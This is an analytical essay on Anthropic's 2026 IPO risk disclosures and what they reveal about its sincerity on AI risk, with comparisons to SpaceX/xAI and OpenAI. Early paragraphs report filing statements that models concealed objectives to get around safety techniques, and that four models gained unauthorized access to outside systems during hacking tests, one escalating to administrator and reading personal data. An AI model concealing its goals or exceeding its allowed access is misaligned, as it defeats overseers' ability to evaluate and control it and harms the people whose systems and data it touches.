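*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's S-1 has about 69,800 words. That is nearly 30% of the filing. The length is weak evidence of a focus on misalignment, because the section also covers ordinary matters such as competition and the price of computing power. The risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words, although few people think quantum computers will escape human control. Meta's has only 15,600 words, but it comes from the company's 2012 filing as Facebook, long before it trained frontier models.

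The wording of Anthropic's warnings to investors is more informative. Anthropic referred to concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) also quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

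Anthropic was quite specific about misalignment. Nolan reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, much of which its models now carry out. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a flaw in one model could pass into the next, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models".

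Some of the disclosures were about past incidents. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it found to become an administrator, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

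The warnings grew stronger in at least one respect as the sale approached. In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic added that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Rijo. Three days later, METR published its estimate of how much faster the company was moving, though Anthropic probably knew the result by November 2.

#### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

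Mowshowitz thinks it did, by "quite a lot." He objects that the mentions of existential risk are too brief and in the passive voice. Hubinger had written in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as City AM reported. The nearest equivalent in the S-1 refers to concerns that exist, including inside the company, without identifying who holds them or how likely they think the disaster is.

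Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes the related complaint that the harms appear in the filing only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic". The prediction that the company would describe the danger in business terms was therefore largely right, although the filing still includes the sentence on existential risk.

A prospectus is supposed to describe costs to investors, so securities lawyers would write in this restrained tone for any client. Extinction is also an odd thing to warn shareholders about, since it would hurt everyone else just as much. Both points make the tone less suspicious. But while Anthropic's lawyers had a legal reason to make the warnings strong, the people selling the shares had a commercial reason to keep them mild. If Mowshowitz is right, the commercial reason somewhat influenced what the company wrote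 about extinction. It had less effect on the passages about misaligned models, which are detailed and unflattering.

The filing counts against the idea that Anthropic talks about misalignment only for publicity, because a company with only that motive would prefer to stop when it starts asking investors for money. But Anthropic couldn't easily stop, because it had been warning the public for five years and could easily have been sued over a prospectus that left those warnings out.

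#### Why a risk factor is weak evidence

Lawyers prefer to disclose too many risks because an unnecessary warning rarely leads to a lawsuit, while a missing one often does. Courts are also more forgiving of optimistic forecasts that come with specific warnings. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, notes that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

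As an example with invented numbers, a sincere Anthropic might have a 95% chance of including a warning about existential risk, and a purely strategic Anthropic with the same public record might have a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, so seeing the warning would raise the probability that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to about 51%.

Legal liability also gives Anthropic little reason to avoid exaggerating dangers in its S-1. Investors who lose money can complain that the company hid a danger, but they are unlikely to win damages from it for exaggerating one. The S-1 therefore can't show whether the company's earlier warnings were inflated.

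Chakravorti notes that one of the risk factors Anthropic disclosed to investors is that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a model causes an accident, a victim's lawyer could quote Amodei to show that the company knew about the danger. His essays and interviews therefore have a downside for Anthropic, though probably a very small one unless there is an accident.

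The voluntary parts of the filing are better evidence of what the leaders wanted to emphasize. One is a letter to shareholders, in which the founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". That wording points to misuse more than misalignment. In the lines that Ortutay quotes, they also present Anthropic as a company founded largely to realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

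#### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus covers xAI, so it allows a comparison between two frontier AI companies under the same law. The Straits Times counted about 38 pages of risk factors in a main body of 277 pages, and about 80 pages out of 261 in Anthropic's September draft. SpaceX's 38 pages also cover the dangers of rockets and satellites.

SpaceX warned investors that two modes of its Grok AI, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice, could produce explicit content and misinformation and lead to lawsuits. These modes are meant to be less restrained, so much of that risk comes from features working as designed. Mills writes that before Anthropic, no company in modern history had gone to such "existential extremes" in its risk factors. That claim would include SpaceX, even though Musk has put the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 20%.

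Comparing Anthropic's filing with SpaceX's gives better evidence than Anthropic's alone, because lawyers' habits should affect both companies. If the two companies' leaders state similar fears but only one prospectus discusses them at length, something other than securities law must explain the difference. More people at Anthropic may share the fear. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic sells little except AI, so a disaster could ruin the whole company, while SpaceX would still have its rocket business. Anthropic also had a much longer public record of warnings to stay consistent with.

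OpenAI would be a closer match, but its filing isn't public. It submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and Altman paused the IPO plans in September amid rising fears about AI (Barmann, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*, 2026). If the company revives them, it will have to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors. Readers could then compare what the two companies say about misaligned models, since both sell similar agents and have had accidents. However, OpenAI's lawyers can now copy Anthropic's wording, which will make any similarity harder to interpret.

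### Evidence that isn't public

Internal messages would probably reveal the most about motives. Musk's lawsuit revealed how OpenAI's leaders talked about one another, and a lawsuit against Anthropic could reveal similar conversations there. The most useful messages would be ones written before anyone expected a court to read them, such as one in which an executive calls a safety announcement good marketing or argues for a delay that no outsider would hear about. Even these would need to be read carefully, because lawyers choose the most damaging lines. Anthropic could also withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers, which may include the most interesting arguments about how to word the S-1.

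Records of private briefings to officials would help too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains accusations that Anthropic lobbied against whistleblower protections and against letting the state act before harm occurs, while publicly supporting strong oversight. The records could confirm or refute this. They would be most informative if they covered several companies, since any company's lobbyists probably sound milder than its chief executive does in essays. Journalists can request some records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act doesn't cover Congress.

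Anthropic's safety budget would show how much it spends to address its concern about misalignment. The company didn't disclose the amount in its September draft and told investors that the returns on this spending were unclear, The Straits Times reported. It did release an estimate that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI used about 12%.

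Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. A researcher might spend a month studying one deceptive model on a few machines, so a share of 6% doesn't necessarily mean that safety is a low priority. The figure also covers only one week and doesn't separate misalignment from misuse. To compare companies, outsiders would need the same measurement from each of them over at least a year, along with their spending on staff.

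Even a large difference in these shares would mostly confirm that Anthropic emphasizes safety more, without explaining why. Generous computing budgets attract researchers, so a company that cared only about recruiting might offer them too. The safety share during a shortage of computing power would be more revealing. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which cost far more than its long-term contracts. If managers protected the safety teams' share during those months and told nobody outside, they gave up something valuable without any publicity.

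The best evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings would be cautious decisions that lost it money and that it meant to keep secret. In Spence's model, workers get degrees so that employers will see them, but a company gains no recruits, customers or favorable laws from a sacrifice nobody outside knows about. Anthropic's 2022 decision not to release the first Claude comes fairly close, though the company later publicized it and probably didn't know how much it was giving up.

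A company that chooses which of these decisions to reveal will tend to pick the flattering ones. Suppose managers considered delaying 12 products and delayed 3. If outsiders hear only about those 3, they will think the company much more cautious than it is. They would need to see all 12 cases, with the expected cost of each delay and the reason for each decision. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators could compile such a list, provided Anthropic lets them publish the cases in which it decided against a delay.
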